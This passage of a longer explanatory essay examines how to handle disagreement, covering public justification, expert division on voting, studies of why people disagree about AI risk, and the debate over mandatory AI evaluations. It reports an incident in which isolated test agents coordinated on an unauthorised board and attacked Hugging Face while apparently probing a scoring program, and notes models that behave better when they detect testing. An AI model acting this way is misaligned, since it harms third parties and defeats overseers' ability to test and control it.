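Each person has a different favourite, but all four think A and B are better than no law. Either would be legitimate if the group chose it by a reasonable procedure, such as a vote. C and D would not be, because each is worse than no law in at least one person's view. A critic who uses Gaus's argument must therefore show that some reasonable people would rather have no law than this one, not just that they would prefer a different law.

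With millions of citizens, perhaps no law would pass. Schultz-Bergin explains that letting people object for reasons others do not share greatly increases the number of reasons that can defeat a law. Gaus replies that on many matters people would rather have an imperfect common rule than none. His reply works well for traffic rules, but less well for a minimum wage, which many economists and libertarians would rather do without.

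Whether an objection defeats a law may also depend on what people compare the law with. A libertarian may reasonably prefer no minimum wage to having one, but prefer almost any system of property and employment law to having none. If people judge the minimum wage as part of such a system, the libertarian's objection no longer defeats it. Lister argues that reasonable people will disagree about questions such as how to measure coercion, and so about which laws pass the test. He prefers to apply the test to the reasons people give for laws rather than to the laws themselves. If a reason fails, people should leave it out of the decision, but the state can still act for other reasons.

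A more basic objection is that having no law also burdens people. The philosopher Boettcher argues that a state can coerce people by failing to regulate employment or inheritance. Without a minimum wage, a worker with no savings may have to accept whatever an employer offers, and the police will still stop her if she takes food she cannot afford. She may have as good a reason to object to having no minimum wage as her employer has to object to one. As with the symmetry objection, if each of their objections were decisive, neither arrangement would be legitimate.

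Many defenders of public justification avoid this result by presuming in favour of liberty. The philosopher Stanley Benn, for example, held that a person who interferes with someone else must justify doing so. But someone who thinks that poverty restricts freedom as much as wage laws do can reasonably reject that presumption, or dispute which side is interfering. Dissent therefore defeats the law only if we first accept a contested view about which arrangement needs justifying.

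The requirement also needs a definition of who counts as reasonable. *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* discusses the objection that such theories cannot justify using force to protect basic rights from deeply illiberal people, who may have no reason of their own to accept those rights. A theorist can exclude such people as unreasonable, but then disagreement defeats a law only if the objectors also meet a moral standard.

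### Whether divided experts cancel the duty to vote

Unlike a government, an individual voter can leave the decision to others. Lane argues that widespread expert disagreement can remove a citizen's duty to vote. Voting reliably does good only if people vote well, and he thinks voting well requires justified beliefs about the effects of what they vote for. When experts disagree about enough of the central issues, laypeople cannot have such beliefs. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, they then have no duty to vote.

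For the Washington State vote on the minimum wage, Lane relies on the 2015 poll of 43 economists, in which 26 per cent agreed that a $15 federal minimum would substantially reduce low-wage employment, 24 per cent disagreed and 38 per cent were uncertain. But if experts agree about nine important issues in an election and disagree about a less important tenth, he thinks citizens plausibly still have a duty to vote for the candidate who follows the consensus.

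One possible reply is that a voter using the action threshold can compare probabilities and harms without believing that any particular outcome will happen. Lane answers that the voter still needs beliefs about what each outcome would involve. She can assign a probability to the wage rise increasing unemployment, but she must also know what would follow if it did. Experts may disagree about that too. For example, some may think unemployment lowers inflation while others do not. She can add that question to her calculation, but that may raise further questions on which experts disagree. Lane thinks the voter can finish the calculation only if the experts' disagreements are few and isolated.

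Lane's argument seems to require more precision than a decision needs. If engineers put the damage from a flood anywhere between £50 million and £200 million, the action threshold lies between 1 and 4 per cent, so estimates of 5 and 40 per cent both still favour strengthening the dam. The argument is stronger when nobody can give even rough limits, or when the limits are so wide that they support either choice.

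Another reply is that individual voters' mistakes may cancel out in a large electorate, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Lane answers that when a question divides experts, we should doubt that laypeople are right about it more often than not. He accepts that this does not rule out voters doing better than chance.

Lane acknowledges that his view has the strange consequence that the duty to vote may disappear because a party has improved. Suppose one of two parties rejects the expert consensus on climate change, which gives citizens a good reason to vote for the other. If the first party comes to accept the consensus, the election may depend on issues that divide the experts, and citizens may no longer have a duty to vote.

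There is also a practical worry that less careful voters will decide the question if careful ones stay home because experts disagree. Lane replies that only people who can reasonably think they judge better than others could have a duty to vote for this reason, and that people tend to overestimate their own judgment.

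## What people who disagree about AI risk disagree about

Some researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity this century, and others think that is almost impossible. As with the minimum wage, it is not obvious how much of this dispute is about facts and how much is about values.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists, executives and writers talk about technology, typically for two or three hours. They used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify what the guests in 491 episodes concluded about AI's risks and the reasons they gave.

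### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues sort the reasons, or premises, into five types:

- A *factual* premise says how things are or have been. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said that chatbots give little help with making bioweapons beyond what search engines and libraries already offer.
- A *forecast* says what will happen without saying why, such as that AI more capable than humans will arrive gradually.
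- A *causal* premise says what leads to what, such as that gradual progress gives engineers time to add safeguards.
- A *definitional* premise says what a term covers. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims nobody can test are speculation rather than science.
- An *evaluative* premise says what is good or bad, such as that human company is better than a machine's.

People can make empirical mistakes about the first three types, but evaluative premises express values. A disagreement over a definition may come from an underlying disagreement about facts or values.

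The models then compared every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that contradicted each other, which Koçak and colleagues call divergences. A *root divergence* does not depend on any other, while a derivative one would disappear if the optimist and the pessimist settled its root.

LeCun, for instance, thinks people overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of an AI far more capable than humans. The models found seven divergences between them, but only three roots:

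- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could well-behaved AI systems stop the dangerous ones?
- People have usually found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that history help if the first failure could be the last?

The other four disagreements all depend on the first root disagreement. One of those four is whether AI becomes safer as it improves, as jet engines did. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, so none of the root disagreements is about values.

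### Extinction, jobs and companionship

Koçak and colleagues applied this method to three debates: whether AI threatens humanity's existence, whether it will leave people without work, and whether AI companions are good for human relationships. The table gives each type's share of the root divergences, with its share of all premises in brackets. Definitions account for most of the remainder.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
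|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1 per cent (28.6) | 37.8 per cent (29.0) | 42.3 per cent (24.0) |
| Forecasts | 25.7 per cent (10.7) | 47.8 per cent (18.9) | 10.7 per cent (12.1) |
| Current facts | 19.0 per cent (38.6) | 7.5 per cent (33.8) | 6.9 per cent (34.2) |
| Values | 11.1 per cent (16.6) | 6.7 per cent (15.8) | 33.4 per cent (25.6) |

(The 33.4 per cent for values in the companionship debate is a share of all divergences, not only of roots.)

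In the debate about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Guests often discussed current facts but rarely disagreed about them. More data about today's AI would therefore help mainly if it changed people's views about what AI will do later.

Forecasts matter even more in the debate about jobs. Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they have after earlier inventions. Many pessimists think this time is different because AI can do mental work too.

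The companionship debate was the only one in which values and definitions were more common among the divergences than among the premises. Eugenia Kuyda, who runs a company that makes AI companions, said they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he doubted that comfort from a machine is as valuable as comfort from a person, a question no study of loneliness could settle. But this debate included only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so the excess of values and definitions could be due to chance.

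The first step was to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. Optimists and pessimists contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk, 37 per cent of those on jobs and 26 per cent of those on companionship. Someone can believe both that AI companions help isolated people and that they will draw others away from their friends. Counting optimists and pessimists would therefore greatly overstate how much people disagree about companionship.

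### How far to trust the podcast results

Lex Fridman chose these guests, and they aren't a representative sample of experts. His interviews focus on science and technology, which may encourage guests to give technical reasons. There is also less evidence than there appears to be, because the 7,477 pairs behind the figures for existential risk come from at most 193 conclusions, each used many times. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, causal claims and forecasts were still more common among the roots than among the premises.

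The study covers only the reasons people gave in public, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about the guests' motives. An executive might oppose regulation because it would cost his company money but argue on the podcast that the risks are small.

Language models also did the coding, with two doing each task separately and a third making the final decision. Two doctoral students examined 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that models had written, not with the interviews, and they did not check the later step in which the models decided which premises conflicted and why.

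Values are the hardest part to code because people often leave them unspoken. The models had to infer about 42 per cent of the evaluative premises from the rest of what the guest said. They would have missed a conflict if they assigned the same unobjectionable value to two guests whose real values differed. Koçak and colleagues reply that the method did find conflicts in values over companionship.

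The low figure for values in the debate about extinction may be due more to the question than to the coding. Hardly anyone favours human extinction, so people asked how likely it is have little opportunity to disagree about values. They would have more if they were asked what they would give up to make it less likely.

### Eight weeks of argument

Koçak and colleagues also point out that a very different study reached a similar conclusion. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

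The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields.

Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum and met an opponent for a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position, and the pair looked for questions whose answers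 might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Sceptics | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a powerful language model, that March.

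Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end of the project, each side's summary of its opponents' best arguments closely matched the arguments those opponents gave. It is also not unusual for people in such projects to keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

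The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the difference between 20 and 0.12 per cent does not show how divided experts are in general. In its larger tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The experts' figure was about 8 times the superforecasters', whereas the worried group's final estimate was over 160 times the sceptics'.

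A single percentage can also make people sound surer than they are. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind, and that people should say both how much the evidence supports a claim and how much it leaves open. Two people who did this might find that their ranges overlapped. Many participants in the collaboration did say that their long-range forecasts were very rough.

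### Which questions explain the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues expected some of the gap to come from different predictions about the next few years, so they looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. The best crux for bringing opponents closer was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The median worried participant thought this 25 per cent likely, and the median sceptic 1 per cent.

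Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would then be. Their estimate after a "no" follows from a rule of probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

A worried participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent. She thought a "yes" answer was 31.5 per cent likely and would raise her estimate to 30.5 per cent. A "no" must then lower it to 19.4 per cent, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 is 22.9. The table compares her with a sceptic they call Blake.

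| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows the answer | 0.20 per cent | 22.9 per cent | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22 per cent | 30.5 per cent | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20 per cent | 19.4 per cent | 19.2 points |

Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22 per cent chance of a "yes", so learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about 1 point, or roughly 5 per cent. Blake and Yael were the median pair for this question, so the gap would narrow more for some other pairs. But even the best crux would leave most of the disagreement, and it would narrow the gap mainly because worried people would become less worried if evaluators found nothing.

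Sceptics could not expect to change their estimates much by 2030 in any case. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent likely cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent or higher, because more than a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk is already a risk of more than 0.1 per cent.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did. The worried group would become less worried if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would ignore the answer. For the median pair, learning the answer would on average widen the disagreement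 by about 10 per cent. Like Ann and Beth in Elga's example, the two groups disagreed about whose judgement to trust as well as about the original question.

The two groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in well-being.

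| When one of these outcomes first happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At some point in the next thousand years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

(These are medians, so the columns need not add up.)

Both groups also thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long delay while AI learned to act in the physical world and businesses adopted it. They also doubted that AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, or that killing everyone would be easy for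 it.

The two groups reasoned differently in making these forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and noted that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Both starting points are partly factual, but neither is easy to test by experiment.

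### When both sides are wrong in the same direction

Neither group could persuade the other, and their records over three years give little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts that 169 people made in its 2022 tournament. Across the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Forecasts for 2100 are also much harder to make than forecasts for the next few years.

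Groups that are equally accurate can also make the same mistake. Participants in the tournament forecast when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts predicted 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of their models had reached the gold-medal standard.

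The experts were closer, but both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. Someone who took the midpoint of their forecasts would have predicted 2032 or 2033, which was less accurate than the experts' forecast. The American forecasters who kept underestimating inflation had the same problem.

People who misjudged the speed of AI progress may still be right about its danger. AI that improves faster than expected might be harder to control, or it might help people solve safety problems sooner. But the sceptics' low estimates depended partly on the belief that very powerful AI would take a long time to become dangerous, so evidence of faster progress gives them more reason to reconsider than it gives the worried group.

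### From risk to policy

The podcast study and the adversarial collaboration both measured disagreement about how dangerous AI is. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do, because they may differ over how much a policy would reduce the risk or who should bear its burden.

Suppose two officials agree that there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI accident that would cost £10 billion. A new safety rule would cost £100 million. One official thinks the rule would halve the risk, which makes it worth £250 million. The other thinks companies would evade it, so it would remove only a tenth of the risk, which makes it worth £50 million. They agree about the risk, but only the first should support the rule.

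Now suppose both officials accept that the rule would halve the risk, and that most of its cost would fall on small firms that did nothing to create that risk. If the second official thinks this is so unfair that she gives the cost triple weight, she counts it as £300 million and should still oppose the rule. This time the officials agree on every forecast but disagree about who should pay.

One of the podcast comparisons suggests that values can quickly become part of a disagreement once people discuss what to do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs. Dalio said that governments need a serious plan for the people who lose their jobs, while Altman thought the transition was no cause for concern. Two of their four root divergences were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent help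 for those it harms. In the jobs debate as a whole, values accounted for only 6.7 per cent of root divergences. Altman and Dalio are only one pair, which Koçak and colleagues chose as an illustration, but the comparison fits what the 1996 survey of economists found about the minimum wage.

The reverse can happen too, as with the engineers who disagreed about how likely a dam was to fail but should both have wanted to strengthen it. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25, because both were "too damn high". The groups' median estimates for that event by 2100 were 1 and 32 per cent. Whether both figures justify a particular measure depends on what it costs and how well it works.

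The collaboration did include some questions about policy. The median worried participant thought it 80 per cent likely that by 2030 the United States would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic thought it 10 per cent likely. These answers are predictions of what the government will do, though they are easy to misread as opinions about what it should do. When participants supposed that the government had introduced such a requirement, neither group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe changed.

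They may still have thought testing was useful. Most participants seem to have considered what the new law's passage would indicate about the world as well as what the law would do. A government might require testing because AI had already done something alarming, and that bad news could cancel out the benefit of the tests. To find out what people think the law itself would achieve, a survey would have to ask them to compare two futures that were identical until the government passed the law in one of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, the institute also produces conditional policy forecasts to identify promising policies. Those forecasts would need to make the same distinction.

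## The dispute over mandatory AI evaluations

Participants in the adversarial collaboration predicted whether the United States would, by 2030, require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026, but the European Union and several American states had passed laws that people often describe as requiring these tests.

A mandatory evaluation is a legally required test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, done by its developer or by outsiders. Some of the new laws require something else, such as publishing a safety plan or letting an auditor check whether the company has followed it. Someone can support one of these requirements and oppose another, so a count of supporters and opponents of "mandatory evaluation" may mix answers to different questions.

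### What the law requires

The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers may do the testing themselves, but the European Commission can also run its own evaluations or appoint outside experts to run them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

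In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the Commission's draft rules for these evaluations. Under the draft, the Commission could demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and any access the developer's own employees have.

No American state yet requires developers to let outsiders test their models. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), uses the same basic template. New York's legislature originally included independent audits, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that they were removed during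 months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main terms. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass without any outsider testing its model.

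In September 2026 California passed two laws on evaluators. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), officials must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

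At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that nobody can enforce it in court.

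Two governments have since proposed more. In California, a state agency working with four outside experts has recommended that the state set baseline standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In Australia, ministers announced on 10 November that they would legislate for independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), they have not published a draft bill or a start date, or defined which companies the law would cover.

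| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Who would check what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force and enforceable | Developers test their own models; the Commission can test them too |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers assess their own risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers assess their own risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in January 2028 | Auditors check developers against their own frameworks |
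| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed; rules due during 2027 | Approved evaluators, if a developer hires them |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | External auditors |
| California recommendations | Not law | Licensed evaluators test models against state standards |
| Australian proposal | No draft bill | A government institute assesses models |

### Who supports what

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that they urged AI companies to use evaluators who keep full control of what they publish and who disclose conflicts of interest. A signatory could support these standards without supporting a law that compels testing. The letter also doesn't show how many researchers declined to sign,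 and evaluators would gain work from a mandate. It is better evidence of what evaluators consider good practice than of how experts are divided over mandatory testing.

Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. In a survey that spring by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. That result does concern a mandate, but it is evidence of public opinion in California, not of whether the tests work.

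Opponents of binding rules mostly talk about speed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says Trump is determined to develop AI faster because of competition from China, and he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order against state regulation of AI (Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Companies that operate in several states have a narrower complaint. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), warns of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's reading is more reassuring, since the three states' laws share most of their definitions and thresholds.

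In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety assessments with outside auditing. He argued that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. Two years later he asked officials how to bring in some of the measures he had rejected. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, as well as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) that had defeated companies' security measures. Those events are a good reason to take the risks more seriously. But Newsom will probably run for president, and the public had become alarmed, so his change of mind is weak evidence that the original bill was right.

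Some of the people who most fear AI also dislike the current system of evaluations. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Alfour objects that nobody has to act on the results. Torchbearer Community summarises his point in *Evaluating AI capabilities*, saying that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. Alfour wants stronger constraints on AI companies and Trump wants weaker ones, so counting them together as opponents of evaluations would repeat the mistake of the child whose parents disagreed about how long to study.

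### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. If a model writes working code to break into a test server, evaluators know it has that ability. If it fails, they know much less, because a better prompt or more time might have produced a different result.

Evaluation results can mislead for several reasons. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that a model's training data may include the questions and answers from earlier tests, and that developers often aim for better scores on tests they know. Even a score without these problems can be hard to interpret, since 90 per cent might be excellent on one test and mediocre on another. The evaluation company Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than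 it would in use.

AI agents are especially hard to evaluate. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded after a workshop of specialists that many existing methods are ill-suited to systems that act on their own over long periods and interact with people and other software. The legal scholars Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) also find that short tests and fixed sets of questions reveal little about how AI performs in the real world.

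None of these people concludes that evaluation is worthless. Manheim gives his view of doing without it in his title, and Ho and his co-authors want the law to require evaluation that continues after a system goes into use. They disagree with enthusiasts for testing about how much a particular result shows. More research could narrow this disagreement, for example by comparing what evaluators predicted about a model with what it later did.

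### Whether testing can cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack into computer systems when some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

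The incident shows that an evaluation can harm people who have no part in it. A legal duty to test for hacking ability might lead companies to run more such tests, which could cause more accidents.

It is less clear that the incident counts against a mandate. OpenAI ran the test without any law requiring it, and companies will presumably go on testing dangerous abilities whether or not legislators act. Whether a mandate would make accidents more common depends on what safety precautions it required during tests. If a law doubled the number of hacking tests but required precautions that prevented three-quarters of escapes, there would be half as many escapes as before. If the precautions prevented only a quarter, there would be 50 per cent more.

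California has treated the incident as a case of too little oversight. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. If it is, the incident supports rules on how companies test their models, which could be part of an evaluation mandate or a separate law.

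### Who pays, who gets access and who sets the standard

AI companies usually choose and pay their own evaluators. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful if they want companies to let them back in. At a state senate hearing, METR employee Rif Saurous described "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

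Even mild pressure on evaluators could make a pass nearly uninformative. If an evaluator afraid of losing contracts passed 90 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, a pass would multiply the odds that a model was safe by only about 1.1.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this arrangement with the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. California's experts recommend that the state license evaluators and consider assigning one to each company. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that under Australia's plan, the government's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments.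 This would remove the commercial pressure, though the institute may face political pressure instead.

Evaluators also need enough access to do the job. The 200 signatories asked companies to admit several groups of evaluators and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Under California's recommendations, evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A company might reasonably worry that wider access would make its model easier to steal. Illinois tries to address that concern by requiring auditors to follow the developer's security rules, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.

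The choice of standard may matter most. Companies that write their own, as in Illinois, may promise only what they already do, while a detailed list of tests written by legislators may soon be out of date. *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a middle course proposed by the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton. The state would set a standard for how well a company finds, tests and manages risks, and let the company choose the methods. Charlton compared this with workplace safety and banking supervision.

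Someone still has to judge whether the company has chosen well. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Evaluating a general-purpose model can require experts in fields as different as cybersecurity and mental health.

A badly designed requirement can fail even when companies comply with it. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law seems to have covered too little to meaningfully change employers' behavior.

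### Safety against speed, openness and competition

Required tests could delay a useful medical model by two months, making some patients wait longer for its benefits, but they could also prevent a serious accident that would harm other people. Test results don't show how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

Arguments about China combine that question of value with a forecast. One opponent of a testing requirement may expect it to make American companies lose their lead, while another may expect only a short delay but consider any narrowing of the lead unacceptable. We could distinguish these positions by asking an opponent whether he would accept a requirement that added two weeks to each release and left the American lead intact. If he would, he objects mainly to the expected delay, and evidence about how long tests take should matter to him. If he would still refuse,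 he has another objection, perhaps that the state should not decide which software people may publish.

A similar problem arises when developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run, study and adapt them. The developers cannot recall the copies if a danger emerges later, so testing before release is more valuable. But a long and expensive evaluation might stop a university or small company from publishing a model. People who agree about both effects can still disagree about how valuable free access to the technology is.

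A mandate could also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford evaluators more easily than smaller rivals can. The $500 million threshold in Illinois largely avoids this by exempting small developers. But it also exempts small developers with dangerous models, so where to set the threshold depends partly on how one weighs fairness to small firms against safety.

### What the critics' disagreement supports

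A newspaper could truthfully report that experts and politicians are divided over mandatory evaluations and quote Bauer-Kahan on conflicts of interest. But she wrote the law that creates California's register of auditors and was behind both laws on evaluators that Newsom signed. Her criticism is a reason to change who pays for evaluations, and she clearly does not think it is a reason to abandon outside evaluation.

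Most of the design objections are like hers. People who want a common fund, wider access or better-qualified evaluators reject some version of a mandate, often one that others support. Like Gaus's four people, who each favour a different proposal, they could all prefer several of the available laws to having none. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to survey the critics, asking each to compare a specific mandate with no mandate and then to say whether fixing the fault they had named would change their answer.

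Objections to a law's design can still be a reason to reject the law if nobody can fix the design. For example, if every workable way of paying evaluators left them dependent on the companies, the conflict of interest would be an argument against the mandate itself. The proposals for common funds and state assignment make that unlikely, though nobody has yet tried them on the largest AI developers.

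Legislators have sometimes responded to dissent by weakening a policy. California's SB 53 would originally have required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's supporters removed the requirement "to address opposition concerns". The change made the bill less contentious, but it is not evidence that the audits would have failed, because companies might have objected to effective audits at least as strongly as to useless ones.

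The symmetry objection applies here too, because informed people also dispute the alternative of leaving evaluations voluntary.

### The case against a mandate now

A better argument from disagreement concerns timing. A legal test needs a standard that evaluators can apply the same way to every company. When specialists cannot agree on how to test agents or what a score means, that is direct evidence that no such standard exists yet. The convergence premise, which fails for policies in general, is much more plausible for methods of measurement. Boiler inspectors can follow an established procedure, and if AI evaluators had one that good, we would expect most of them to use it. Some of the doubts come from evaluators themselves, and these deserve extra weight because evaluators have an interest in making their work look reliable.

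A law passed too soon could preserve poor evaluation methods. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting could expose people to serious harm. Companies would have reason to train staff and build software for the tests the law named, and then to resist changing those tests. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

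The EU has already had trouble with another part of its AI Act, on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. The European Commission found that officials had been slow to designate the bodies that would assess high-risk systems, and that agreed technical standards were missing. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

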